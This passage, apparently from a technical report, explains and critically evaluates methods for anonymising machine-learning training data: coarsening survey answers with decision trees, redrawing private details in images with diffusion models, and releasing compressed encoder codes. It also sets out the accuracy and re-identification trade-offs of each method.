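The organisation sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives privacy more weight. Suppose the model predicts whether people have a job, and sex is the only personal attribute. In one group, 90% have a job and half are women, so M is 0.36 for the label and 1 for sex. In another, everyone is a man with a job, so M is 0 for both. At α = 0.7, the penalty is 0.11 for the first group and 0.70 for the second, so the mixed group is the better choice for the tree. At α = 0.1, the penalties are 0.32 and 0.10, so the group of men is better.

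One branch of the tree might split age at 20 and another at 63. The algorithm combines these splits into a single set of age bands for everyone, which keeps every distinction the tree uses. People can then answer each question separately, and every new case falls into one of the bands.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on three US census survey datasets, on employment, income and public health insurance, and on a dataset of patients. The method generally balanced accuracy and privacy better than six alternatives, including equal bands, deleting whole columns and two methods based on neural networks.

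The employment form had 16 questions with 196 possible answers in total. With α = 0.7, the algorithm reduced the possible answers to 34, and the model's error rose by only one percentage point in a matched test. Ten questions, including those about race and ancestry, became unnecessary because the algorithm merged all the answers to each into one category. Ages 20 to 63 became a single band, and 24 levels of education became about five.

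The simulated attacker had the broad answers and the sample of full records, and trained a network to guess people's exact answers. The network got 23% of them wrong on average. Always guessing the most common answer would get 27.5% wrong, so the broad answers reduced the attacker's error rate by only 4.5 percentage points. For sex, the attacker was wrong 48% of the time, close to random guessing. These averages understate the risk to some people, since an attacker who answers only when most confident is right more often.

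The scheme sets no minimum group size either. With trees of the same size and other values of α, between 10 and 120 combinations of broad answers each matched only one of the 223,531 people, so the data would fail even k = 2. A much smaller tree, with four end points, left at least 1,900 people in every combination.

The sample of full records can be fairly small. Using 5% of the training records, or 3% of the whole employment dataset, gave almost the same results as using all of them. However, 3% of this dataset is still at least 6,700 people.

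### Redrawing images

For images, newer programs try to preserve accuracy by redrawing private details realistically. In March 2026, Dinh and Jin (2026), in *Unsafe2Safe*, described one that works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, checks each photograph for private details such as faces, health conditions and vehicles.
2. It writes a caption for each flagged photograph that leaves these details out.
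3. A language model writes an editing instruction that suggests invented substitutes.
4. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, redraws the photograph according to the instruction.

Dinh and Jin trained classifiers on the altered photographs and tested them on unaltered ones. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on two datasets, one of objects and one of indoor scenes such as bars. The last two columns show how closely faces and text in the altered indoor photographs matched the originals, where 1 means unchanged. DeepPrivacy2 and FaceAnonSimple are programs that replace people or their faces.

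| Training images | Objects | Indoor scenes | Face similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 94.3 | 83.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 94.6 | 84.0 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| FaceAnonSimple | 94.8 | 84.0 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Unsafe2Safe, instruction only | 94.8 | 77.1 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Unsafe2Safe, instruction and caption | 92.9 | 80.7 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Unsafe2Safe, editor trained for anonymising | 95.1 | 81.7 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

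On indoor scenes, Unsafe2Safe lost 2.2 to 6.8 points of accuracy, while the other two programs lost none. But Unsafe2Safe also hid far more. Posters and signs may help a network tell one kind of room from another, and Unsafe2Safe rewrote them, while the other programs left most text readable. Training the editor on examples of anonymised pictures reduced the loss from rewriting. On objects, the differences were less than a point and may be due to chance.

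The program also reduced captioning accuracy only slightly. A model trained on its pictures scored 1.36 to 1.39 for agreement with human captions, depending on the editor, compared with 1.41 for a model trained on raw pictures. In answering questions about pictures, a model trained on the program's pictures was 70.9% accurate, compared with 60.6% for one trained on raw pictures. Redrawing people is unlikely to improve a model by ten points, so the model trained on raw pictures may have been trained poorly.

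The evidence that the program protects privacy is weaker. In a separate test, the first step missed 2.5% of pictures with private content. Another vision-language model rated how well the program had removed private details from the captioning pictures, and scored it at most 37 out of 100, compared with less than 2 for FaceAnonSimple.

*Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method that redraws whole bodies. The method adds only 60% of the full noise to each person in the picture before a diffusion model removes it, so some of the original shape and colour survives. It also draws people at up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, compared with 256 × 256 for DeepPrivacy2.

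The researchers trained a network on altered street scenes to label the pixels showing people, then tested it on unaltered scenes. The table shows how much its labels overlapped with the correct ones, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. The other columns show how often a recognition program correctly identified people in two collections of full-body photographs. All figures are percentages.

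| Treatment | Overlap for people | People identified, Market1501 | People identified, LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 94.4 | 69.6 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 62.4 | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| New diffusion method | 77.0 | 67.8 | 41.6 |

The diffusion method cut the loss from 21.2 points to 6.6, but left people much easier to identify. It hid faces well, lowering a face recogniser's accuracy from 89% to 3%. Clothing colours probably made many people identifiable, because the recognition program relied heavily on them. An attacker who trained on altered pictures might identify even more people. The small pictures in Market1501 also put a method designed for high resolution at a disadvantage.

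The scores for riders are a reason for caution about the accuracy figures. They rose from 44.3 with raw training images to 56.2 with the diffusion method and 58.7 with DeepPrivacy2. Chance differences between training runs could explain these gains, and could have affected the scores for people too.

### Compressed codes

In *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, Samuelson (2026), an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, claims that organisations can protect their data without any loss of accuracy. A neural network called an encoder runs inside the organisation and compresses each record into a few numbers. Samuelson trains the encoder to keep whatever predicts the label. An outside company then uses the numbers to train the final model.

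On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the encoder turned each image's 784 pixels into two numbers. Logistic regression was 92.4% accurate on the raw pixels and 98.6% on these codes. Encoding can't add information about the label, but the codes gave higher accuracy because a deep network had already processed the images. Ordinary deep networks have exceeded 99% on these digits since the late 1990s, so a fair comparison, with a deep network trained on the raw pixels, would probably show a small loss.

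Three other tests used a neural network as the final model. The AUC rose by 1.5 points for loan defaults, 0.3 for credit-card defaults and 1.7 for mammograms. These comparisons are fairer, but the encoder still adds layers and training that the raw-data model lacks. The results are good evidence that codes can preserve most of the information needed for one task. However, the organisation has already done most of the learning before it releases the codes, and Samuelson acknowledges that the outside model can often be very simple.

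The paper's main theorem shows that the encoding has no exact inverse when the code contains fewer numbers than the input, because a continuous encoder must then give some different inputs the same code. The theorem assumes that the inputs can vary freely in every dimension, and it does not limit how much an attacker can learn without an exact inverse. For example, deleting one pixel from a photograph of a face meets the same conditions, and nobody can recover that pixel with certainty, but the face remains easy to recognise.

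Samuelson then applies the theorem to data stored with finite precision, where the argument no longer holds. Some conceivable inputs must share a code, but two 32-bit numbers allow about 18 billion billion codes, enough for each of the 30,000 customers in the credit-card dataset to have a different one.

Samuelson also argues that an attacker without the encoder has no chance of reconstructing a record. The argument assumes that the attacker doesn't know what kind of data the codes represent or how many numbers each record contained, and adds up the uncertainty over every possible count. Samuelson says this sum is infinite even if the probabilities of larger counts fall exponentially. That is wrong if the uncertainty grows in proportion to the count, because the sum is then finite. For example, 1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ and so on adds up to 2. A real attacker may also know that the codes come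 from a bank's loan applications, and may have seen the form.

In Samuelson's simulated attacks, networks trained to reconstruct the inputs did no better than a simple guess on any of eight datasets. Attackers who had examples of codes matched to a particular attribute could infer that attribute on two of the eight. On MNIST, they could tell whether a digit was odd or even with an accuracy 35 points above guessing. This is expected because the codes are designed to reveal the label, which in MNIST is the digit. If the label were a diagnosis, the codes would reveal the diagnosis.

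The codes are better described as encoded personal data than as anonymous data. The same record always produces the same code, so an organisation with the encoder and its customers' records can find anyone's code. The system also keeps track of which code belongs to whom, so that it can return each prediction to the right customer. For the organisation, the codes are therefore pseudonymised data. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, they might still be anonymous for an outside company, but the company would have to establish that for each use. Samuelson asserts, without examining this question, that the system fits the GDPR.

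### One task at a time

Data prepared for one task can be nearly useless for another. In the earlier example, merging hospital nurses with guards, and dental nurses with receptionists, kept the accuracy of predicting night work at 85%. But only half of each merged category works in health care, so if someone later used the same data to predict who works in health care, the best achievable accuracy would be 50%, compared with 100% on the raw data. Merging the two groups of nurses instead would have kept it at 100%. Similarly, the single age band from 20 to 63 on Staab and colleagues' form works for predicting employment but would work poorly for predicting heart disease.

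A second version of the data for the second task restores the accuracy but weakens the protection. If an attacker can tell that "hospital nurse or guard" in one version and "hospital nurse or dental nurse" in the other describe the same person, that person must be a hospital nurse. Staab and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker two coarse versions of the same records. The attacker's error was 0.47 with one version, 0.48 with the other and 0.45 with both. An organisation that expects several tasks should therefore choose one set of bands for all of them, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat on each.

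Changing the type of model causes fewer problems. Staab and colleagues found that their bands worked well with different types. Redrawn photographs are also less specialised. Dinh and Jin used the same set of altered photographs for captioning and for answering questions, since their program tries to keep everything that is not private.

### Combining raw and anonymised data

Using raw data from other sources can also recover some accuracy, for example by pretraining on public raw data and then fine-tuning on anonymised data. Dinh and Jin fine-tuned existing models in this way, and the models still lost 2.2 to 6.8 points on indoor scenes. They did not train the same models from scratch, so their results don't show how much pretraining helped. Feldman and Zhang compared ready-made features with training from scratch in a 2020 experiment, but they removed random pictures rather than anonymising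 any.

Another option is to ask a small group of people for consent to use their raw data. Staab and colleagues' result with 5% of the training records suggests that such a group could be enough to choose the bands for everyone else. The organisation could also use these records to adapt a finished model to raw inputs, for example to correct a network that has learned to detect blur. The closest measurement comes from Hukkelås and Lindseth, who found a gain of three to seven points in 2023 when they left the smallest people in street scenes unaltered. Those people appeared in the same pictures as the anonymised people, so data from a separate group of volunteers might help less.

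Even a small set of raw data is valuable for testing, but its size limits how small an accuracy loss it can detect. Suppose one model is trained on raw data and another on anonymised data, and exactly one of them is right for 10% of people. With n people in the test set, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.10 / n). For 1,000 people, this is one percentage point, so the test can reliably detect only losses of more than about two points. Detecting a one-point loss takes about 4,000 people. The organisation should not also use these people's data to choose bands or adapt the model, because the test would then overstate the model's accuracy.

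Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. If patients with a stigmatised disease refuse more often, the raw set may contain too few of them to show that the model misses their disease.
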